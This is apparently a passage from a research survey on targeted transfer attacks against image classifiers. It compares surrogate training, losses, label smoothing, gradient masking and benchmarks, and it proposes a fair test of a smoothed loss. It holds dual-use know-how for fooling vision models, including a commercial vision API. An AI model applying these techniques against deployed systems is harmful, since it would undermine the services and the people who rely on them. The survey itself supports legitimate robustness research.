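The gain from adversarial training depends heavily on the perturbation bound. At a bound of 4 on ImageNette, the adversarially trained surrogate did no better than the ordinary one on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. SAM was the best single method on CIFAR-10 but trailed the others on ImageNette. SAM raised the similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, and adding Jacobian regularisation raised it to 0.219. Adversarial training left the similarity almost unchanged at 0.139, so the benefit of adversarial training presumably comes from smoothness.

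Improving the surrogate can raise targeted transfer success more than improving the attack. At a bound of 8, plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-18 made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 70.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding momentum and diverse inputs raised this to 87.5%, while plain PGD on a surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation reached 97.2%. The attacker has to train that surrogate, but can then reuse it for any number of images.

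SAM also helped on full ImageNet with vision transformers, which developers often train with mixup and other strong augmentation. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded 37.6% of the time using the standard version and 69.9% using a version trained with SAM. The comparison is imperfect because only the standard network had been pre-trained on a larger dataset.

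In *Teach Me to Trick*, softer labels from a distillation teacher also made surrogates worse. Softening the logits during the attack is therefore safer than training a surrogate on softened labels, and the attacker can adjust or remove the softening afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy as the default loss in all their surrogate comparisons, so their results do not show whether the logit loss keeps its advantage on a smoother surrogate, or whether it would restore transfer from a label-smoothed one.

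### Victims that only look robust

Training the victim on smoothed labels appears at first to be a remarkably good defence. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* used s = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, which gives the correct class a weight of 0.19 and each of the other nine 0.09. The smoothed network still classified 94.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.4% for the same architecture without smoothing. Under a direct untargeted PGD attack with a bound of 8, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the smoothed network's accuracy was about 75%, well above that of two adversarially trained networks.

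The apparent defence became substantial only when the amount of smoothing, s, exceeded about 0.3, and it was strongest at 0.9, far above the 0.1 common in training.

Other attacks broke it. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a more successful attack. Madry and TRADES are the two adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | Smoothed, s = 0.9 | Madry | TRADES |
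|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 67.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| PGD with a margin loss, 20 steps | 74.1 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| Restarts with different target classes | 25.0 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Restarts from varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss barely helped, but starting from better points removed the defence almost completely. Transferred images also succeeded far more often than images made with the smoothed network's own gradients. The transfer figures may use a different scoring rule or set of images, because TRADES's 88.6% is higher than its 84.9% accuracy on clean images, but the gap between 74.8% and 8.2% is too large for such a difference to matter much.

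These transfer tests were untargeted, but Zhang and colleagues also tried targeted ones. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 34.6% of targeted and 72.3% of untargeted images succeeded on a label-smoothed VGG-16. On an ordinary VGG-16, the rates at a bound of 8 were 32.7% and 71.4%. They do not state the bound for the smoothed victim, but if it was also 8, smoothing the victim gave no protection. When the surrogate was label-smoothed too, success on the smoothed VGG-16 fell to 11.9% for targeted images and 46.7% for untargeted ones.

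The images transferred well even though the gradients of the ordinary surrogate and this smoothed victim were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.014. Gradient similarity is useful for predicting transfer only if the victim's gradient contains some information about where its decision boundaries are.

### Gradient masking

A network's gradients are masked if an attacker who follows them misses adversarial images that exist nearby. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied how label smoothing causes this masking. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a low-compute form of adversarial training, which adds random noise to each image and then takes a single gradient step. They tested the networks with 20-step PGD.

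Without smoothing, single-step training gave little real robustness, and PGD measured this correctly. With large random noise, accuracy under attack was 0%. When they kept the noise the same but gave the correct class a weight of only 0.25, accuracy rose to about 75%. Most of this effect disappeared when they replaced the single training step with ten steps. They argue that several published defences owed part of their apparent robustness to the same combination of smoothed labels and single-step training.

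Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They argue that smoothed labels always produce weaker training gradients, because the predicted probability is closer to a smoothed label than to 1. This is true only until the network becomes confident. If the correct class has a label of 0.9 and the network predicts 0.99, the derivative is −0.01 with a one-hot label and 0.09 with the smoothed one. The argument also concerns the gradients that update the weights, whereas an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels.

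The cap on the margin suggests a simpler mechanism. Training with label smoothing penalises margins above or below the cap, so the margin may be almost flat around a typical image. Small bumps in the surface then determine the gradient's direction. A sign-based attack still takes full steps, but in directions that may not lead to a boundary. This would explain why varied starting points worked so well, since they move the image off the flat region before the attack begins. It would also explain why PGD did slightly worse than a single large step.

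Transferred images avoid the problem because they do not depend on the victim's gradients. If transferred images fool a network more often than direct attacks do, developers can infer that the direct attacks are probably failing for lack of a good gradient.

Naseer and colleagues build on this by using a second network, without masked gradients, to guide a direct attack on the defended network. One part of their loss steers the defended network's output in the adversarial direction found on the second network, and another rescales the logits before cross-entropy. They argue that plain transfer is weaker because the perturbation contains noise specific to the network used to produce it.

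### Networks trained with negative smoothing

Negative smoothing removes the cap on the margin. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* compared it with positive smoothing in model inversion attacks. In these attacks, the attacker knows the network's weights and adjusts the input of a face generator until the network classifies the generated face as a chosen person. A second network, Inception-v3, then checks whether the face shows that person. The table gives the results, in percent, for ResNet-152 on two collections of celebrity photographs.

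| Training labels | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, attack success | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 94.9 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| s = 0.1 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
| s = −0.05 | 91.5 | 14.3 | 83.6 | 26.4 |

These attacks are targeted in that each has a chosen class, but they do not measure adversarial transfer as the usual ImageNet test does. The attacker works directly on the network under attack. The test resembles transfer in that a second network, which was not used to make the image, must assign it to the chosen class. However, the attacker can create an entire face instead of adding a faint perturbation to a photograph of something else.

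That difference probably explains why positive smoothing helps here and hurts in transfer attacks. The face generator keeps the image realistic, so the attacker can move far towards the tight cluster of training images that smoothing creates. A transfer attack must find useful directions within a small distance of an unrelated photograph, where a smoothed network's gradients are least reliable.

Negative smoothing disrupted the attack mainly by making its gradients erratic. When the attack started from the same generated faces for all three networks, it succeeded 83.3% of the time with one-hot training, 85.4% with positive smoothing and 17.1% with negative smoothing. On the negatively smoothed network, gradients at successive steps often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. The attack normally uses the Poincaré loss, but the gradients were just as unstable with cross-entropy, so the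 instability comes from the network.

The protection was inconsistent. On CelebA with DenseNet-121, negative smoothing lowered attack success only from 76.5% to 72.7%. It also did not noticeably affect an inversion attack that uses only the network's predicted labels to estimate the distance to its decision boundaries.

That last result suggests negative smoothing would give a victim little protection against transferred images, which also do not depend on the victim's gradients. A negatively smoothed network would probably be a poor surrogate for a plain iterative attack, because successive steps would cancel out. Momentum or averaging gradients over several transformed copies of the image might help, but these experiments did not test either.

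## How reported gains are tested against baselines

Researchers who propose a loss usually show that it beats cross-entropy on the standard ImageNet test. The size of the gain depends on how hard the test is and how well they ran the baseline. The gain often shrinks when both losses are used in a stronger attack.

### Tests that separate the losses

An easy test can hide differences between losses. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the logit loss both reached about 88% success after 100 steps when some surrogates closely resembled the victim. They then built images on three of four models (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and tested them on the fourth, so that no surrogate shared the victim's architecture. The logit loss did far better than the others, and Po+Trip sometimes did worst. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test, Po+Trip was the weakest loss.

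The target's rank on the clean image matters as much. Zhao and colleagues tried six ranks, and Weng and colleagues later ran the same test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. These are the targeted success rates in percent:

| Target's rank | Po+Trip, Zhao and colleagues | Logit, Zhao and colleagues | Logit, Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy, Weng and colleagues |
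|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82.6 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 77.4 |
| 10th | 77.6 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 58.6 |
| 200th | 58.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 49.7 | 26.9 |
| 500th | 53.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 43.1 | 23.7 |
| 800th | 49.1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 37.0 | 16.7 |
| 1,000th | 38.2 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 25.1 | 7.0 |

In the first paper's figures, cross-entropy is the best loss when the target is the second most likely class and the worst at every other rank. When the target is the least likely class, the logit loss succeeds about twice as often as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy concentrates on the target's strongest competitor. This does little harm when the target already ranks second, because the original class is probably its only serious competitor.

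Changing the perturbation bound can also reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues varied the bound, they compared the logit loss with TTP, which trains a generator for each target class, rather than with another loss. They used ResNet-50 as the single surrogate and four ResNets of different depths as the ensemble.

| Bound | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121, ensemble | VGG-16, ensemble |
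|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

With one surrogate, the generator leads on both victim models at a bound of 16 but on neither at 8. The researchers suggest that its perturbations depend on large, recognisable patterns of the target class, which need a larger bound. A loss that also builds up strong target features could lose some of its advantage at a small bound for the same reason, so a comparison of losses at 16 alone is incomplete.

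Their last test used Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They built images on all four networks together and counted a success if the target, or a label close to it in meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. Out of 100 images, cross-entropy succeeded on 7, Po+Trip on 8 and the logit loss on 18. They also took an untargeted measure, counting how often the true label disappeared from the list, and there cross-entropy and the logit loss tied at 51, while Po+Trip reached 44.

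### An unstable baseline

In the ranked-target test, the two papers' figures for the logit loss differ by less than two points at every rank. For the least likely target, the papers report 52.8% and 52.4% with the logit loss, but 25.1% and 7.0% with cross-entropy.

A third run supports the higher figure. *Everywhere Attack* repeated the test for the least likely class with 200 steps and obtained 25.8% with cross-entropy and 51.6% with the logit loss.

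The discrepancy changes how large a gain Weng and colleagues can claim. Dividing the logits by T = 5 gave 58.8% on these targets, which is 8.4 times their own cross-entropy result but only 2.3 times the 25.1% in the earlier paper. Their margin-based calibration scored 23.0%, more than triple their own baseline but slightly below the other two baselines. T = 5 beats the logit loss by about six points whichever paper's logit-loss result is used, so that lead is the safer figure to quote.

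Several explanations are unlikely. Different images, targets or network weights would have moved the logit loss too, and so would a much shorter run. Nor did the second team run cross-entropy badly in general, since their 42.7% for random targets almost equals the earlier paper's 42.6%. The mismatch between their own random-target and 500th-ranked results is a better clue, because it affects only two of their losses:

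| Loss | Random target | 500th-ranked target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 76.5 | 51.6 | −24.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 23.7 | −19.0 |
| T = 5 | 77.8 | 75.8 | −2.0 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 71.5 | −0.3 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 79.2 | +2.0 |
| T = 10 | 77.0 | 79.2 | +2.2 |

The two losses that fell are the ones whose gradients shrink most during an attack. Margin-based calibration divides the logits by a gap that can start near zero and then keeps growing, which shrinks the gradients. The pattern would make sense if the code for the ranked-target test added raw gradients to the momentum sum, because early steps would then dominate the sum for these two losses.

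The algorithm printed in *Everywhere Attack* is evidence against this explanation, because it also adds gradients without dividing them, yet its cross-entropy result is normal. However, the printed version may omit a division that was performed in the experiments. Low-precision arithmetic is another possible explanation, since it could round cross-entropy's tiny gradients to zero without affecting the logit loss, but it explains the fall in margin-based calibration less well. The published descriptions don't show whether either explanation is correct. Testing them would take four runs of 1,000 images, using cross-entropy on the least likely targets with each form of momentum in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

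### Gains over stronger attacks

Object-based diverse inputs (ODI) is a stronger transformation than ordinary diverse inputs. At each step it renders the image on the surface of a 3D object, such as a pillow or a book, with a random viewpoint and lighting. Its designers used the logit loss. Weng and colleagues replaced that loss and kept the rest of the attack, with these average success rates in percent on nine victims:

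| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.6 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| VGG-16 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 16.3 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, T = 5 adds an average of 2.1 points across nine victims. Two of the nine are adversarially trained networks on which every attack scores below 2%, which lowers the average. It is fairer to compare results on the three victims that also appear in the standard test: DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. On these, T = 5 beats the logit loss by an average of 3.7 points with ordinary diverse inputs and 2.2 points with ODI.

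More surprisingly, with ODI, T = 5 beats the logit loss in the VGG-16 row, although it did clearly worse on this surrogate with ordinary diverse inputs. The best temperature therefore depends on the image transformation as well as the surrogate, so a value tuned for one attack may not suit another.

A short second stage of fine-tuning can close much of the gap between losses. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) start from an image that an ordinary attack has optimised for 160 steps. They then fine-tune it for a few steps using features from one of the surrogate's middle layers, strengthening those that support the target and weakening those that support the original class. They take a weighted average of the images along the way, where earlier fine-tuning methods kept only the final one, because fine-tuning tends to circle the edge of a good region instead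 of settling in the middle. The baselines without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | With fine-tuning | Logit | With fine-tuning | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 11.3 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 53.2 | 25.8 | 2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.0 | 50.7 | 42.6 | 60.1 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 69.3 | 31.4 | 9.1 |
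| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 25.1 | 12.3 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Fine-tuning cuts the logit loss's average lead over cross-entropy from 11.8 to 5.8 points across all twelve pairings. Part of this reduction comes from the averaging used in fine-tuning. Without it, fine-tuning raises cross-entropy's success rate only to 34.8% when attacks transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16.

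The fine-tuning stage partly explains the convergence. It measures the importance of features by the gradient of the target's logit, whichever loss produced the starting image, so a cross-entropy attack with fine-tuning ends by following something close to the logit loss. The result shows that a few steps with another objective can recover much of the transfer success lost by using cross-entropy, but not that cross-entropy is a good loss for a whole attack.

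The same paper also compares losses at a smaller bound, which is rare. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten target classes, the fine-tuned logit loss averaged 59.1% across three victims at a bound of 16, and the fine-tuned attack of Weng and colleagues averaged 59.6%. At a bound of 8, both averaged 30.6%.

*Everywhere Attack* narrows the gap differently, by attacking nine randomly chosen blocks of the image along with the whole image at every step. The table gives average success rates in percent on four victim models, without and with the blocks. "Margin" is again the attack by Weng and colleagues.

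| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 → 36.8 | 38.6 → 49.7 | 39.9 → 51.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 → 30.5 | 24.2 → 38.5 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 → 10.2 | 7.7 → 15.2 | 6.8 → 13.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 → 6.0 | 2.1 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 8.8 |

The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrinks on the first three surrogates, most sharply on DenseNet-121 (from 15.5 to 8.0 points), but grows on Inception-v3. The loss still matters, but less than the choice to attack the blocks. These gains also required extra computation that the table does not show and the baselines did not receive, because the surrogate processes ten images per step instead of one.

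Su and colleagues equalised the computation, but they used the logit loss throughout their main experiments, so their results don't show whether temperature or smoothing would improve RaPA, their method of randomly deleting weights. They also tested RaPA on stronger surrogates. Adding it to a surrogate retrained by one method raised average success on six transformer-based victims from 20.6% to 58.3%. With a surrogate retrained by a different method, which already reached 42.2%, RaPA added only 9.4 points.

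### How large a difference 1,000 images can show

A success rate measured on a sample of images has a sampling error. If n images are a random sample and a share p of them succeed, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The logit loss's 72.5% targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, measured on 1,000 images, has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points. Halving that margin to ±1.4 points would take 4,000 images.

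Comparing two attacks on the same images requires a different calculation, because both will succeed on the easy images and fail on the hard ones. Those images don't show which attack is better, so a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the b images on which the first attack alone succeeds and the c images on which the second alone succeeds. If the attacks were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to be in either group. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

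*Everywhere Attack* reports 70.0% for the logit loss and 70.8% for "Margin" from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a difference of eight images. If "Margin" succeeded on every image the logit loss did, plus eight more, p would be 0.008, which is strong evidence of a difference. If it succeeded on 58 new images but failed on 50 where the logit loss succeeded, p would be about 0.5. Both cases give the same success rates, so researchers should publish the outcome for each image.

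Sometimes the totals are enough to judge whether a difference is significant. On Google Cloud Vision, Weng and colleagues counted 16 successes for the logit loss and 15 for T = 5. If both attacks used the same 100 images, b and c differ by one and p is 1, however much the successes overlap. The logit loss also had 18 successes against 7 for cross-entropy. That difference is probably real, since p is at most 0.043, again assuming the same images. *Everywhere Attack* raised the logit loss from 6 successes to 11 on the same service. That increase cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, because even five gains and no losses give p = 0.0625. Its improvement to clean feature mixup, from 26 to 47, is significant at that threshold.

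Besides sampling error, some outcomes change between runs because the diverse-inputs method draws new random transformations each time. In their main experiments, Weng and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces this variation but not the sampling error from using only 1,000 images. Averaging over many victims does not remove that sampling error either, because all the victims receive the same images. An analyst can handle both problems by resampling whole images and keeping each image's results on every victim and in every run together.

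Tuning s also biases the comparison. Suppose ten values of s were equally good, each with a true success rate of 72.5% and independent errors. On 1,000 images, the best of the ten would appear to beat the average by about 2.2 points by chance. Testing all ten on the same images makes their errors similar and the bias smaller, but many published gains are no larger than 2.2 points.

### What the benchmarks add

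In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench to compare more than 30 methods under the same conditions. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the victim networks classified correctly, a perturbation bound of 8 and 100 steps. Ten networks, including transformers and other recent architectures, served in turn as the surrogate. They tuned each method on 500 separate images and repeated the final test on 15 victims that they had not used for tuning.

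Their main results are for untargeted attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the losses for targeted ones, but they do show how much a gain can depend on the rest of the attack. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy in percent, where lower means a stronger attack. The simple version uses plain I-FGSM, and the strong version adds momentum and four kinds of random change to the image or perturbation. FIA, NAA and ILA++ are attacks on middle-layer features.

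| Method | Simple version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 91.6 | 42.4 |
| FIA | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| NAA | 72.7 | 42.6 |
| ILA++ | 79.9 | 41.5 |

NAA improves the simple attack by 19 points but does not improve the strong one, and FIA makes the strong one considerably worse. Li and colleagues also examined three methods that average gradients over many altered copies of the image, one of which computes 20 gradients per step. When they gave a plain baseline the same alterations and the same number of gradients, it did better than all three. The gains credited to the methods' other ideas apparently came from the extra averaging.

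The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does include targeted losses. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 steps, the success rates in percent were:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | HGD (defence) | Average, seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 5.0 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Logit | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 32.6 | 14.6 |
| Weng and colleagues | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 30.8 | 14.4 |
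| Clean feature mixup | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |

There is no row for plain or smoothed cross-entropy, so the benchmark cannot show how much the other losses gain over it.

Transformations made a much larger difference than losses. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, averaged 53.0% across the benchmark's twelve victim models, including the defended ones, while ODI averaged 15.4%.

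The benchmark also shows that absolute success rates carry over poorly between papers. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Weng and colleagues measured 62.4% for the logit loss with diverse inputs and 76.8% for ODI. In the benchmark, the figures are 22.8% and 21.3%, so ODI no longer leads. The benchmark uses smaller images and recommends newer ResNet weights. Its stated default is momentum, so it may have run the logit loss without diverse inputs, which would lower that rate further. A new loss should therefore never be compared with a number copied from another paper. The researchers also recommend comparing attacks within one category and reporting how much computation each one uses.

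Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) proposed stricter protocols in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that untargeted success at a bound of 16 can come from general damage to the image, which lowers accuracy even when two networks share no particular weakness. Their main test is untargeted at a bound of 4, with an additional targeted test at 16. They count only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. They also test transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

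The best of seven attacks from ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 71.9% against three modern victim models in the usual untargeted test. With a perturbation bound of 4, its average was 14.3%. In the targeted test, the best average was 11.7% at a bound of 16 and 0.3% at a bound of 4.

The targeted figures probably understate what these attacks can do, because the classifier tests ran for only ten steps. The researchers infer from high success on the surrogate that the optimisation did not fail. But success on the surrogate usually peaks long before transfer does, and two of the seven attacks hit the target on fewer than 30% of images even on the surrogate. The best attack, OPS, reached 4.4% on a Swin transformer in these tests. It reached 24.8% on one in the February benchmark, which ran it for 300 steps, though the two tests may have used different versions of the network.

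Their targeted test at a bound of 4, which they call overly strict, is also of little use for comparing losses because almost every attack scores zero. The same-architecture test is more useful. At a bound of 4, untargeted images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time, so a varied set of victims should include networks that differ in training as well as architecture.

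### A fair test of a smoothed loss

To be useful to an attacker, a smoothed target label has to beat cross-entropy and should also compete with the logit loss and a well-chosen temperature, which already provide most of the known gains. The following design would test this with moderate compute.

| | Choosing s and T | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 from ImageNet's validation set | 4,000 others |
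| Surrogates | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16, ViT-B | The same four |
| Victims | MobileNet-v2, Xception, PiT | The other three surrogates, ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B, MLP-Mixer |
| Losses | s = −1, −0.1, −0.01, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5; T = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | The best s, the best T, cross-entropy, logit |
| Bound and targets | 16, random | 16, random; then 8, and the least likely class |

The researchers would try six values each for smoothing and temperature, so that neither benefits from a longer search. For each surrogate, they would choose one smoothing value and one temperature, and fix both before seeing any results on the final victims. The victims used for tuning should not be closely related to the surrogate, because close relatives can favour a temperature that is too low.

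The code needs checking before the experiment starts. Setting s = 0 must reproduce cross-entropy, T = 100 should nearly match the logit loss, and a very large negative s should match relative cross-entropy. In attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on the usual 1,000 images with the older weights, cross-entropy should succeed about 43% of the time on random targets and 25% on the least likely ones, and the logit loss about 72% and 52%. A cross-entropy result near 7% would reveal the problem described above, which could inflate a gain.

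Researchers should test every loss with the same transformations, normalised momentum, arithmetic precision and number of passes through the surrogate. The loss takes almost no time to compute, so equal passes mean nearly equal running time. They should record success on saved PNG files at 20, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. If either the smoothed loss or its best competitor is still improving at 300 steps, the comparison should use the 1,000-step results.

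They should then repeat the final test with a stronger attack, such as clean feature mixup, and retune s and T for it, since the ODI results show that the best setting can change. A further run using a ResNet-50 trained on smoothed labels as the surrogate would show whether smoothing the attack's target helps or hurts in that case.

The main comparison should be between the best value of s and the best value of T, with results averaged over the final victims and the error estimated by resampling whole images. If the two attacks disagree on a fifth of the images, 4,000 images are enough to detect a two-point difference on a single victim about 80% of the time. With 1,000 images, the difference would have to be about four points to be detected as often.

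Zhao and colleagues reported a speed of three seconds per image for 300 steps. At that speed, the tuning would take about 20 hours on one older graphics card, and the first final test would take another 53 hours if the other surrogates run about as fast. The extra bounds, targets and longer runs would multiply the total time, but the work is easy to split among several cards.

If a negative smoothing value s beats cross-entropy but only matches the best temperature T, an attacker would have no reason to switch from temperature scaling to label smoothing. The exception would be if one value of s worked on every surrogate model, while T had to change from one surrogate to the next.
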